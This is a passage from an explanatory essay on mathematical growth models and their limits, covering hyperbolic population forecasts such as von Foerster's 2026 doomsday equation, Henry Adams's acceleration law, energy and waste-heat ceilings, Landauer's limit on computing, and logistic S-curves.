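We also have to decide what A measures. Chess programs have improved roughly in a straight line on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one will beat the other. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of ten to one. If a program gained 100 points a year, for example, it would improve linearly in Elo, but its strength would grow exponentially, by 78% a year. Ord points out that it is unclear whether linear or exponential growth better describes progress in chess.

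Taking the logarithm of a quantity turns exponential growth into linear growth, and doubly exponential growth into exponential growth. So whether growth counts as super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure the quantity. An infinity is harder to remove, because if A passes every finite number before a certain date, so does log A.

The approach to that date can look very different on the two scales. In Moravec's first model, as Sandberg describes it, the speed of computers rises exponentially with knowledge, and knowledge grows at a rate set by the speed of computers. Suppose knowledge is the natural logarithm of speed, speed starts at 1 and knowledge at 0, and both become infinite after exactly one year. One second before then, computers are more than thirty million times faster than at the start, but knowledge has risen only to about 17.

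Some changes of measure do remove the infinity. Engineers often judge a machine by its mean time between failures. Suppose a machine does one task a day and fails at 10% of them, and its failure rate drops by one percentage point a year. Its reliability rises in a straight line from 90% to 100% over ten years. The mean time between failures is one day divided by the failure rate, so it is 10 days at the start, 20 days after five years and 100 days after nine. At year ten it is infinite, which only means that the machine has stopped failing at that kind of task.

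Ord, who uses this measure as an example, compares the infinity to a coordinate singularity in physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, the boundary from within which nothing can escape. Physicists took decades to establish that this infinity came from the coordinates he had used. No change of coordinates, however, removes the infinity at the centre of the black hole.

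He gives the same warning about the time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It measures the length of the tasks a system can complete, based on how long they take people. A system with an infinite time horizon could do the kinds of computer task in the test perfectly and at any length, but it might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person does to learn something new.

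### What an infinity in a model means

Hardly anyone expects progress to become infinite, so the disagreement is about whether an equation that contains an infinity is useful. Sandberg quotes economists who consider such an equation implausible. They require that knowledge never become infinite in finite time and never have been zero at a finite time in the past. Of our three cases, only exponential growth meets both requirements. With r at 1.2, A becomes infinite at year ten, and with r at 0.8, A was zero ten years before the start.

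Sandberg thinks these requirements are too strict, because a simplified model of a complicated process need not hold for all time. Theories of gravity contain infinities too. In Newton's theory, the force between two point masses grows without limit as the distance between them shrinks to zero. The theory still predicts the paths of planets very well, because planets stay far apart. Sandberg would judge a growth model mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

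An equation that reaches infinity at a finite time will stop applying sooner than an exponential, but not necessarily at a lower level of A. Suppose A cannot rise above 100,000. In our illustration, hyperbolic growth reaches that ceiling at year nine, and exponential growth reaches it at year 23. The hyperbola could still describe growth very well for most of those nine years.

The date at which a model reaches infinity may also be informative. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, uses it to estimate when a change of regime will occur, though he allows that the change could be "a disaster, or a breakthrough".

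Sornette and Cauwels are more pessimistic, at least about financial markets. They argue that hyperbolic growth must reach a point where something changes, while exponential growth and logistic growth, which levels off at a ceiling, contain no internal cause of instability. In a market, they expect the change to be a crash or a substantial correction. They compare the process to a dripping tap. As the neck of water holding the drop thins, the stress on it increases, which makes it thin faster until the drop falls.

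In the case of the tap, the singularity in the equations does coincide with a break. But we know this from the physics of water, and we could not tell from the equations what breaks without knowing what they describe. The argument about markets similarly depends on an account of how investors behave, in which they buy because others are buying and may then all sell at once. Anyone who predicts that technology will crash because its growth is hyperbolic needs a comparable account of technology. In the example of the growing population, we can infer only that the population must depart from the equation before it reaches infinity at 69.3 years.

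One response in *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* makes nearly the opposite claim, that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". A resistive term is like drag on an engine. The mathematics is right if the resistance eventually grows faster than the drive. If it grows more slowly, hyperbolic growth can still reach infinity. The commentator says such resistance always exists, which is plausible in a finite world, but we would still need to know how strong it is.

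If we subtract a resistive term of 0.00005A² from the equation with r at 1.2, A levels off at 100,000. If we subtract 0.000000005A² instead, it levels off at 10 billion. When A is 32, even the larger term reduces the gain by less than 0.2%, so someone watching at that stage could hardly detect it. Without resistance, A would reach infinity at year ten in both cases, so we can't use that infinity to predict how high the plateau will be.

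We also cannot tell from it whether the system will be destroyed. Suppose that a system breaks when A reaches 1,000, as a rotor bursts at a certain speed. It breaks after about seven and a half years with r at 1.2, and after nearly 14 years with r at 1. With r at 0.8, it breaks after nearly 30 years, even though its growth rate falls throughout. If nothing intervenes, the system breaks in all three cases, and a higher r only leaves people less time to prevent it.

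## Forecasts of unbounded growth and what became of them

Several people have fitted a curve to centuries of accelerating growth and calculated when it would reach its limit, or infinity. Three of these forecasts are old enough to check, at least in part.

### Henry Adams and the doubling of coal power

In *A Law of Acceleration*, the American historian Henry Adams (1904) measured progress by the power that people drew from coal. He estimated that this power doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, a 64-fold increase. Part of the increase came from better engines, which he estimated were getting three to four times as much power from each ton by 1900. On his figures, the tonnage of coal used therefore grew 16- to 21-fold.

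Adams thought ocean steamers gave the easiest measure. A passenger in 1905 could buy the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean. Halving that figure every ten years gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough, though he did not compare it with any actual ship's engine.

A steady ten-year doubling is exponential growth of about 7% a year. To show that the growth rate had risen, Adams needed doubling times for earlier centuries, but he had very little data. He suggested fifty years, or perhaps twenty-five, for the eighteenth century, and said the choice mattered little until people admitted that there was an acceleration.

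Adams wrote that fifty years earlier scientists had taken it for granted that the acceleration could not last, and that followers of John Stuart Mill had grown old waiting for a stationary period to follow. According to Engelsberg Ideas' *Is energy the god of progress?*, the dynamos at the 1893 Chicago World's Fair led Adams to anticipate "infinite costless energy within a generation". The discovery of radium then convinced him that the supply of force was inexhaustible.

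The prospect alarmed Adams. The new forces flung a man about "as though he had hold of a live wire or a runaway automobile", which he called nearly the exact truth for an elderly gentleman in Paris who expected an accident whenever he drove down the Champs Élysées. In this image, the man is in danger even if the machine does not break. Adams left open how the acceleration would end. The human mind might swing into a new equilibrium like a comet, burn up like a meteoroid, or reach its limits of growth like a vegetable.

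Henry Adams calculated dates for the phases of history in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay finished on 1 January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. He compared these phases to ice, water and steam, and supposed that each lasts, in years, the square root of the length of the one before. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years gave way to a Mechanical Phase of 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase about four. Thought would reach "the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". If the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, the final date would be about 2025.

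These dates depend on his decision to count in years. Three hundred years are 3,600 months, whose square root is 60 months, so the Electric Phase would end in 1905. They are also 30 decades, whose square root is about five and a half decades, so the phase would end in 1955. The series could also continue forever, because the square root of any number above one is also above one, and every later phase would therefore last more than a year. Adams reached a final date by stopping at the Ethereal Phase, when thought would have no subject left but itself. Even then he considered two outcomes, an indefinitely long stationary period or human control of cosmic forces.

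Adams's coal-power curve is easier to test. Ten more doublings would have made the power used in 2000 about a thousand times that of 1900. By common estimates, the world used roughly ten times as much energy in 2000 as in 1900, a doubling about every thirty years. Adams counted useful power rather than fuel, but even a further fourfold gain in engine efficiency would have raised useful power only about fortyfold. Growth fell far behind his curve, but energy use did not collapse.

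### The population equation of 1960

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), of the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, went further than Adams and published an equation in which population reaches infinity on a particular day. *Doomsday* starts from the usual model of a population in a limited environment, in which the growth rate falls as numbers rise because individuals compete for food and space. That model had fitted fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

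They argued that humans are different because they communicate and can form coalitions. If the coalition is strong enough, the whole population resembles a single player whose only opponent is nature. More people may then make life safer and more comfortable, so that the population grows faster. They therefore let the growth rate rise with the population N:

growth rate = a₀N^(1/k)

This is the power-law growth equation again, with r equal to 1 + 1/k, and its solution is:

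N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

The population becomes infinite at time t₀. To find the constants, they collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and discarded any that seemed to repeat another source. The best fit gave k = 0.990, K = 179 billion and t₀ = 2026.87, which is Friday, 13 November 2026. With these values r is about 2.01, so the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. They estimated the uncertainty in t₀ at five and a half years either way, which is too wide to predict a particular day.

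The table compares the equation with the actual population, in billions:

| Year | Equation | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.0 |
| 1993 | 5.47 | about 5.5 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

The 1960 figure comes from *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (Johansen and Sornette, 2001). The same paper dates the fifth billion to 1987 and the sixth to 1999, and the 1993 figure is the midpoint between the two. The 2020 figure comes from *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025). In early October 2026, five weeks before the date in the title, the equation gives about 1.7 trillion people, roughly two hundred times the real number.

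For more than thirty years the equation seemed to predict population well. Stuart Umpleby's list of follow-ups includes a 1987 item in *Science* headed "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms wrote in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, about halfway between the equation's publication and the predicted date, the population was still ahead of the forecast.

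But the growth rate already no longer matched the equation's. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1970, when the equation gave 1.7%, which put the population above the curve. By 1993 the equation gave 2.9%, while the actual rate between 1987 and 1999 averaged about 1.5%. The totals agreed closely in 1993 because the curve was catching up with a population whose growth had slowed.

The slowdown was also hard to see because the number of people added each year kept rising after the growth rate had begun to fall. The fourth billion took 14 years to add, the fifth took 13 and the sixth took 12.

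### Why nobody was squeezed to death

In their 1960 paper, von Foerster and colleagues mocked both sides of the argument about overpopulation. Pessimists feared famine, but they pointed out that food production had kept pace with population for a hundred generations, and they expected this to continue for at least three more. They wrote that their great-great-grandchildren would therefore not starve but would "be squeezed to death."

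The equation would have failed before anyone was squeezed for room. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains, so a year and a half before the final date, the population would have to double in nine months. Even if every woman and girl were pregnant, births in that time would increase the population by only about half, ignoring twins. At the start of those nine months, the equation gives about 120 billion people, or some 2,300 per square mile of land, which is less crowded than Bangladesh is today. It gives one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before the population becomes infinite.

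Population growth slowed long before it reached a limit set by human biology, because people had fewer children. In the early 1960s women had an average of about five children, and now they have a little over two. Death rates fell over the same decades, so famine and crowding did not stop the acceleration.

"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed lower fertility as the remedy for runaway population growth. It described a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would hold the birth rate level with the death rate by keeping the average family just above two children. Its suggestions included legislation and heavy taxes on larger families. Some governments used coercion, China's above all, but fertility also fell in many countries without it. The world has come close to the recommended family size without any such mechanism.

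Their reasoning about cooperation had some merit. Johansen and Sornette describe a model by the economist Michael Kremer in which better technology produces more food, more food supports more people, and more people produce more inventions. Output per person stays at subsistence level because population growth absorbs every improvement. The population's growth rate is then proportional to its size, almost exactly as in the 1960 equation. Kremer tested this against population estimates going back to one million BC and found that the growth rate had risen roughly in line with population. Estimates for such remote times are very uncertain, but we have good reason to think the long acceleration was real and that positive feedback helped drive it.

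Von Foerster and colleagues assumed that higher living standards would keep making the population grow faster. People continued to cooperate, invent and grow richer, but richer families generally chose to have fewer children. The feedback loop broke at the step from prosperity to population growth, and the 24 estimates, which stopped in 1958, contained no sign of it.

This is a counterexample to the idea that accelerating systems always destroy themselves. Population growth sped up, with interruptions, for thousands of years and then slowed without a collapse. But the slowdown depended on decisions about having children, so it doesn't tell us whether technology would slow as gently. The population also remains large and may have overshot what the Earth can support, a possibility discussed below with the models of resource collapse.

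The 1960 paper drew quick responses. Time's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D.* called von Foerster the latest person "to cry extinction of the human race". On 24 March 1961, *Science* published an eleven-page exchange with objections from Robertson, Bond and colleagues (1961), in *Doomsday*, and contributions from the three original authors. Umpleby lists a 1962 follow-up by the same authors, "'Projections' versus 'Forecasts' in Human Population Studies".

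A projection works out what would happen if a trend continued, whereas a forecast claims that it will continue. The subtitle of the 1960 paper is a projection, because it says the population will approach infinity only "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". But the paper also makes two forecasts. It expresses "considerable confidence" that technology would keep pace for three more generations, and it claims to be able to predict doomsday to within about ten years. The second forecast has failed, since the population is nowhere near the curve.

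### A change of regime around 2052

Four decades later, Johansen and Sornette published their own date, knowing that population growth had slowed. They fitted curves to world population from year 0 to 1998 and studied world economic output over the same period, as well as stock-market indices such as the Dow Jones, extended back to 1790. They concluded that population and the economy were both heading for a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years.

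To explain the shared date, they used a model in which knowledge and capital increase each other. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to A^θ × K^β, where A is the stock of knowledge and K is capital. If capital is fixed, knowledge reaches infinity in finite time only if θ is above 1. If capital grows with knowledge, θ and β only need to add up to more than 1. If both are 0.6, for example, knowledge reaches infinity when capital grows with it, but not when capital is fixed. Knowledge and capital can therefore both reach infinity on the same date, even if neither would do so alone.

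They read the date as the sign of an abrupt change of regime, and they expected friction and the finite size of the world to soften it. Their example was a coin spinning on a table. As the coin settles, it rattles faster and faster. In an idealised theory it turns infinitely many times in a finite period, but air drag and contact with the table stop a real coin. The coin comes to rest undamaged, so the example doesn't support the suspicion that acceleration destroys things.

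On this view, the peak in population growth in 1970 was an early sign of the transition. It came roughly 80 years before the critical date, which Johansen and Sornette considered close because 80 years is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied. They had a reasonable precedent in physics, where friction and finite size round off singularities. But their fit did not predict when growth would peak or how fast it would then fall. They took the slowdown as support for the theory, but continued acceleration would have supported it too, so it is hard to say what population figures before 2052 could count against it.

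They also left open what the new regime would be. Humanity might enter a severe recession, with wealthy communities living behind fortifications. It might move smoothly to an economy that values knowledge over material wealth, or colonise other planets and begin a new acceleration. Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* extrapolates hyperbolic growth to about 2040 and interprets the singularity as the arrival of a "global brain", formed by people and a highly intelligent web. All of these futures are compatible with the same kind of curve.

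The historical data may not require a hyperbola. Johansen and Sornette report that the economist Robin Hanson described world output as the sum of three exponentials, for hunting, farming and industry, each growing more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Overall growth accelerates as one gives way to the next, but the sum never becomes infinite at a finite date.

### How the date moves with the data

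Von Foerster and colleagues believed that the predicted date became more accurate as the record grew longer. With the evidence available in his time, they wrote, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. If so, later estimates should have settled on one date. But the published fits to world population have moved steadily later:

| Last data point | Fitted by | Date of infinity | Years ahead |
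|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026 | 69 |
| 1970 | Johansen and Sornette | 2034 | 64 |
| 1980 | Johansen and Sornette | 2043 | 63 |
| 1990 | Johansen and Sornette | 2043 | 53 |
| 1998 | Johansen and Sornette | 2056 | 58 |
| 1999 | Johansen and Sornette | 2062 | 62 |
| 2020 | Bellina and colleagues | 2084 | 64 |

The studies used different formulas and early data, so the rows are not strictly comparable. Even so, 62 years of new data moved the predicted date 57 years later. Each fitted curve reached infinity between 53 and 69 years after its last data point.

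The most recent points had the most influence. When Johansen and Sornette removed all the data before 1500, the date moved only from 2056 to 2058, but it moved to 2062 when they added a single point for October 1999. Their range of 2052 ± 10 excludes the fit that ended in 1970, which they judged inconsistent with the others.

The 1960 equation shows why the date recedes. In it, the time left before the infinity is 0.99 divided by the growth rate, so at 1.5% a year, 66 years remain. If a population grew at 1.5% forever, it would have no infinity ahead, but anyone who matched the equation to its current growth rate would always find one 66 years away. This is only part of the explanation, because the published fits use the whole record, not just the latest growth rate.

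If the growth rate falls, the predicted date of the infinity moves later by more than a year each year. Applied to the actual growth rate in 1970, the rule puts the infinity in about 2017. The rate in the 1990s puts it in about 2059, and the rate in the early 2020s, a little under 1%, puts it in about 2125. If the population stopped growing, the rule would give no date.

The predicted date also depends on the formula. A simple hyperbolic curve gave Johansen and Sornette a date of 2078. They then added waves that become shorter as the critical date approaches, which cut the typical error to about a quarter of its previous size and moved the date to 2056. But another solution with the same waves gave 2079. The wavy formula has seven numbers that must be estimated from the data, and the series to 1998 has only 18 points. Johansen and Sornette noted that population figures for past centuries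 come from statistical models. A close fit to such figures may partly reflect the assumptions of the people who estimated them.

Their fits to the Dow Jones index were no more stable. The best fit put the singularity in 2053 and the next best in 2046, although their errors differed by less than one part in ten thousand. The best fit also implied that the index would reach between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020. The index passed 36,000 in 2021 and 40,000 in 2024. That was a reasonable forecast for twenty years ahead, but it is little evidence for a singularity in 2053, because many curves without a singularity pass through similar values.

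Bellina and colleagues tested such dates on several kinds of data. Their fit to world population from 1000 to 2020 gave 2084, with a statistical error of only 0.6 years. That error measures only how closely the data determine the date if the hyperbola is the right curve. The fit implies that a population of eight billion grows by about 120 million a year, but the actual increase between 2020 and 2023 averaged about 75 million a year.

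They obtained 2048 from world economic output. They also fitted two lists of major events in the history of the universe, life and civilisation, in which the gaps between events shrink towards the present. One list gave 2058, with an error of about 18 years. The other gave 2016, which had already passed, and they attributed this to where the data series ended. Earlier studies had found 2029 and 2027 for the same two lists.

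Bellina and colleagues also question whether growth would ever become infinite. In their equations, it does so only when change is continuous. If growth happens in separate steps, as births and inventions do, the numbers can rise extremely fast but remain finite after any finite number of steps. For the list that gave 2058, the stepwise model predicts further milestones in about 2045 and 2065, the second of which falls after the supposed singularity.

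A fitted date is poor evidence of when growth will slow, because the equations do not include resource shortages, falling fertility or any other limit on growth. Bellina and colleagues therefore conclude that the date of the singularity is practically unrelated to any such limit. They mention an earlier estimate that put a singularity in output per person in 2005, close to the financial crisis of 2008, and regard the match as a coincidence. The equation behind that estimate did not represent banks or mortgages, so it could not have predicted a financial crisis.

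## Physical limits and how far away they are

Energy is the best place to start in working out when physical limits must end growth. Every physical activity uses it, and physicists know how much sunlight reaches the Earth and how the planet sheds heat.

### Four centuries of energy growth

World energy use grew by 2–3% a year for most of the past century. In *Limits to economic growth*, the physicist Tom Murphy (2022) assumes 2.3% annual growth, which multiplies energy use by ten every century, and puts present use at 18 terawatts (18 trillion watts). Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre facing the Sun. The Earth reflects about 29% of this and absorbs the rest, which over the area of its disc comes to about 123,000 terawatts, or some 6,800 times what people use.

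For a quantity that grows exponentially, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate the time to a ceiling with a formula of this form:

years = ln(ceiling ÷ present level) ÷ growth rate

If human energy use keeps growing at 2.3% a year, in about 380 years it will have increased 6,800-fold and will equal the energy the Earth absorbs from the Sun (ln 6,800 ≈ 8.8, and 8.8 / 0.023 ≈ 380).

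Fusion would not extend this growth for long. It could run on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. By Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, the oceans' deuterium holds more than twenty million times as much energy as the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium. This deuterium would last over 25 billion years at today's rate of energy use, but only about 880 years if use grew by 2.3% a year.

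Leaving the Earth would also raise the limit. On his blog, Do the Math, Murphy calculated that energy use could keep growing by 2.3% a year for 1,350 years if people surrounded the Sun with perfect solar panels. After that they would need other stars. But even if they spread at the speed of light, the volume they could reach would grow by less than 2.3% a year once its radius passed about 130 light-years, a small fraction of the Milky Way's width of about 100,000 light-years.

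Murphy uses these dates to show that the trend cannot continue, and expects it to end much sooner. His graph suggests that growth in energy use has been slowing for fifty years. Nachtrieb and Smith consider whether AI could speed it up instead. They estimate that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and that its demand had grown by about 15% a year over the previous five years. If all energy use grew that fast, the 380 years would shrink to about 59. But a sector can grow at 15% a year while it is small and slow down long before it makes up most of the total.

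### The heat that energy use leaves behind

Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, whether it drives a car or a computer. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and the power it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. If people release more heat, the planet warms until the outgoing radiation again balances the incoming energy. Murphy's equation for the average surface temperature in kelvins is:

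T = ((S + w) ÷ 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here S is the sunlight absorbed per square metre of the Earth's disc, about 960 watts, and w is the waste heat per square metre of the disc. The constant σ, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸, relates temperature to radiated power. The 4 appears because a sphere has four times the area of its disc, and the 33 is a rough allowance for the greenhouse effect. Without waste heat, the equation gives 288 kelvins, or 15 °C, which is close to the Earth's actual average temperature. When waste heat equals absorbed sunlight, it gives 63 °C.

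Waste heat currently warms the Earth very little. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts it at 0.04 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, compared with 2.7 for the greenhouse gases people have added. The paper also discusses two thresholds. Some ecological models suggest that a rapid warming of about 6 °C could cause a global collapse of biodiversity, and at an average temperature of roughly 57 °C the planet could start to lose its water. The table uses the figures above to illustrate when growth of 2.3% a year from 18 terawatts would reach these and other levels.

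| Event | Years from now |
|---|---|
| Waste heat warms the Earth by 6 °C | 280 |
| Average temperature reaches 57 °C | 370 |
| Energy use equals absorbed sunlight | 380 |
| Average temperature reaches 100 °C | 415 |
| Ocean deuterium runs out | 880 |
| Energy use equals the Sun's output | 1,330 |

Murphy's climate model is very simple, but a better one would not change the result much. Abbot and Malani (2025), in *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth*, used results from global climate models, which disagree about whether the Earth needs 10% or more than 21% extra heating to start a runaway greenhouse effect. Either way, they estimated that growth would start one in about 300 years. Balbi and Lingam assumed slower growth of 1% a year and still found that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of exponential growth.

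Engineering remedies would not delay overheating for long if energy use keeps growing. In Murphy's equation, blocking out the Sun completely would postpone boiling by only 17 years. Cutting the waste heat from each unit of energy by 90% would postpone it by a century.

Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight that panels collect would have warmed the Earth anyway. Only the part that the ground would have reflected is extra. Balbi and Lingam calculate that solar power could, at best, cause about 30% of the warming that the same amount of nuclear power would. But it cannot supply more energy than the sunlight that arrives, and by their equation, covering the whole planet with perfectly black panels would warm it by about 27 °C. According to *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential*, real panels convert about 20% of sunlight into electricity,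 the absolute limit is about 70%, and closing that gap would supply 54 more years of growth.

Abbot and Malani point out that people could avoid the waste-heat problem by moving power plants or industry into space. They would then face the limits set by the Sun and the speed of light. So energy use cannot grow forever at any constant percentage rate, and growth of 2.3% a year could not continue on Earth for five centuries.

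### Growth without more energy

Economic growth need not require more energy. Economists call this separation decoupling. Abbot and Malani give the example of television, which lets one stage entertain far more people than could ever fit around it. They break down the growth of energy use between 1965 and 2020 as follows:

energy growth = population growth + growth in income per person − growth in output per unit of energy

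Energy use grew by 2.07% a year, which is population growth (1.54%) plus growth in income per person (1.73%), minus growth in output per unit of energy (1.2%). If population and energy use stayed constant and output per unit of energy kept growing at 1.2%, income per person could also grow at 1.2%. If population stayed constant but income per person kept growing at its past rate, energy use would grow by only 0.53% a year. Abbot and Malani estimate that the Earth would then take 1,500 to 2,000 years to become uninhabitable.

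Murphy replies that efficiency has physical limits as well. Electric motors already turn 80–90% of their electricity into motion, so they can hardly improve. LEDs are ten times as efficient as old-fashioned bulbs, but only a factor of three remains before they reach the theoretical limit for white light. Engines and power plants that run on heat face a limit that depends on their temperatures:

maximum efficiency = 1 − (cold temperature ÷ hot temperature)

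An engine running between 1,500 kelvins and a room at 300 kelvins can convert at most 80% of its heat into work, and real engines convert much less. In a second post on Do the Math, Murphy estimated that overall efficiency could perhaps double. At 1% a year, doubling would take 70 years and a fourfold gain would take 140.

Further growth would then have to come from activities that need very little energy. Suppose these make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the whole economy keeps growing tenfold a century. The other, physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy finds this absurd, because food and energy would become almost free, so one person could buy them all and raise the price.

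This argument is weaker than the one about heat. A necessity can take up a small part of an economy, and Abbot and Malani estimate that energy now accounts for only about 2% of the value of output. But so far energy has been cheap and people have bought it in growing quantities. If supply were fixed while incomes rose, people might bid up the price, and energy's share of spending need not keep falling. Murphy concedes that the end of economic growth follows less directly from physics than the end of energy growth does.

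Abbot and Malani also estimated how long technology could delay the waste-heat limit. Their model has a parameter for how quickly new ideas become harder to find. When they set it at 0.9, growth never reached the limit. At 1 it took more than a thousand years, at 1.1 less than two hundred, and at 2.5, the median of earlier estimates across several industries, less than a hundred. In the model, the economy keeps growing at its past rate, and energy use rises to make up for any shortfall in technological progress. An early date therefore means growth would need an implausible amount of energy, so in practice growth would probably slow down instead.

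### Heat and distance in computers

Computing looks like a better candidate for growth without more energy, since engineers have made computers billions of times more efficient since the 1940s. But here too there is a minimum. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer, at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

heat = kT ln 2

Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Before the erasure the bit could be 0 or 1, and afterwards it is 0 either way. Under the laws of motion, that difference cannot vanish, so it passes into the surroundings as disorder, which is heat. At room temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. A colder computer would release less, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy saved to keep it cold.

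A current AI chip uses very roughly a trillionth of a joule for each arithmetic operation, enough to erase about 350 million bits at Landauer's limit. If we assume, for illustration, that each operation requires 10,000 erasures, chips could become about 35,000 times as efficient before reaching the limit, which is 15 doublings. A computer that avoided erasing bits could in principle go below the limit, but engineers would have to build it very differently, and it would still need to erase errors.

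The speed of light limits how fast the parts of a computer can work together. Light travels 10 centimetres in one cycle of a processor running at 3 billion cycles a second, and would travel only a tenth of a millimetre in one cycle of a processor a thousand times as fast. Designers could make the machine smaller, but then the same heat would have to escape through a smaller surface. They could also let distant parts work separately and exchange results less often, which suits some problems better than others. The limit is still far above the speed of signals in a brain, the fastest of which travel at around 100 metres a second, about three million times slower than light.

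AI data centres draw tens of gigawatts, according to Nachtrieb and Smith. If they now draw 30 gigawatts and eventually used all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, their power would increase about four-millionfold, or 22 doublings. Combined with the 15 doublings in efficiency, this would let AI computing grow about 140-billion-fold. If it doubled every year, it would reach that limit in 37 years. The 10,000 erasures are a guess, but an error of a factor of a thousand would move the date by only ten years.

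### How much time a higher ceiling buys

Suppose a quantity doubles every year and its ceiling is a million times its present level. It reaches the ceiling in twenty years, because twenty doublings multiply it by about a million. Raising the ceiling a thousandfold, to a billion, adds only ten years. *Exponential Growth* illustrates this with bacteria that double every ten minutes and fill their jar at noon. An explorer finds three more jars of the same size, and the bacteria fill them all by 12:20.

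Physical limits prevent endless growth, but they may be too far away to prevent a technological singularity. A quantity that doubles every year becomes about a million times as large in twenty years. If a singularity required a thousandfold increase, it would come after about ten years, whether the ceiling was a million or a billion times the starting level. If the ceiling was only 500 times the starting level, growth would stop after about nine years and the singularity would never come.

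The physicist Baird (2013) argues in *When will the technological singularity occur?* that scientific limits are one reason a singularity will never happen. He defines a singularity as an event in which technological advances become "essentially infinite", and limits do rule that out. They do not rule out Vinge's singularity, which does not need endless growth. But nobody knows how much better hardware would have to become for Vinge's singularity, so we cannot assume that physical limits allow that much improvement.

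The waste-heat limit is a poor reason to expect technology to stall this century. If energy use grew 2.3% a year, it would increase less than sixfold by 2100, and waste heat would still be tiny compared with sunlight. A forecast that progress will stop sooner has to be based on a lower limit.

### Ceilings below the physical ones

Ord lists several places where AI systems that improve their successors might level off. The highest is the limit of intelligence itself. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world, could not predict chaotic systems far ahead, and could lose a game if its opponent started with a decisive advantage. Resources may impose a lower limit. A system that used the energy of a whole galaxy might be more intelligent than one that used a single star, but spreading that far would take a very long time.

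Other limits come from the methods people use. The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may get much less intelligence out of that chip than some other algorithm would. Training data may be missing, especially for skills that people find hard to put into words. Progress could also stop earlier because of a weakness in the AI that started the process, or because the system becomes too large and complicated to improve. Ord therefore thinks it is a mistake to assume that an intelligence explosion would end in a perfectly rational machine. Two explosions could also end at different levels of intelligence.

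Progress can stop at the lowest of these limits, even if all the others are much higher. Baird noted in 2013 that the aeroplane speed record had stood for 37 years. That record, about 3,500 kilometres an hour, is roughly 300,000 times slower than light. Aircraft never get close to the limit set by relativity, because friction with the air heats them at high speed and few customers will pay for the extra fuel. American energy use also stopped growing exponentially in recent decades, according to Do the Math's *Discovering Limits to Growth*, although the country's temperature was nowhere near boiling point.

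People can sometimes get round the lower limits on growth, for example by replacing silicon or collecting more data, but they cannot get round the speed of light. The limits that we can calculate most reliably are therefore often too high to help us predict when growth will stop, and the lower ones are hard to estimate because they depend on inventions that nobody has made yet.

We also cannot tell from a limit how growth will end. *Kardashev's Conundrum* (2026) describes ten scenarios by Haqq-Misra and colleagues for the next thousand years of human technology. Technology has stopped growing in three, has collapsed in two, oscillates in one, and is still growing in four. The scenarios are possibilities, not forecasts, so we can't infer from these counts which outcome is likely. Murphy considers a steady level of energy use the happier outcome but expects a peak and decline, because people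 may notice too late that they have overshot what the Earth can sustain.

Baird's examples end in different ways. When wind shakes a bridge at its natural frequency, the swings can grow exponentially until the bridge breaks. Aircraft speeds levelled off without a breakdown. Both kinds of growth had to end in a finite world, but predicting when, at what level and with how much damage requires knowing how steel and air behave.

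## S-curves and chains of S-curves

The lower ceilings are hard to calculate in advance, so a forecaster may hope to estimate them from the data. Growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling, and the way it slows might show how high the ceiling is.

To get the simplest model of such growth, we start with exponential growth, in which a quantity X gains aX per unit of time, and subtract a braking term that grows with the square of X:

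dX/dt = aX − (a/M)X² = aX(1 − X/M)

While X is small, the brake has little effect. When X reaches the ceiling M, the drive and the brake cancel and growth stops. This is logistic growth, and the engine with drag described above follows the same equation, with a = 0.5 and M = 500. The growth rate, a(1 − X/M), falls from the beginning, but the amount gained each year keeps rising until X reaches half the ceiling.

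The solution is the S-curve:

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date when X reaches half the ceiling. Long before then, the S-curve almost coincides with the exponential Me^(a(t − t₀)). The S-curve equals this exponential multiplied by 1 − X/M, so it is only 10% below the exponential when X is at 10% of the ceiling, and 50% below when X is at half the ceiling.

As an illustration, suppose X starts at 1 and a is 0.5 a year:

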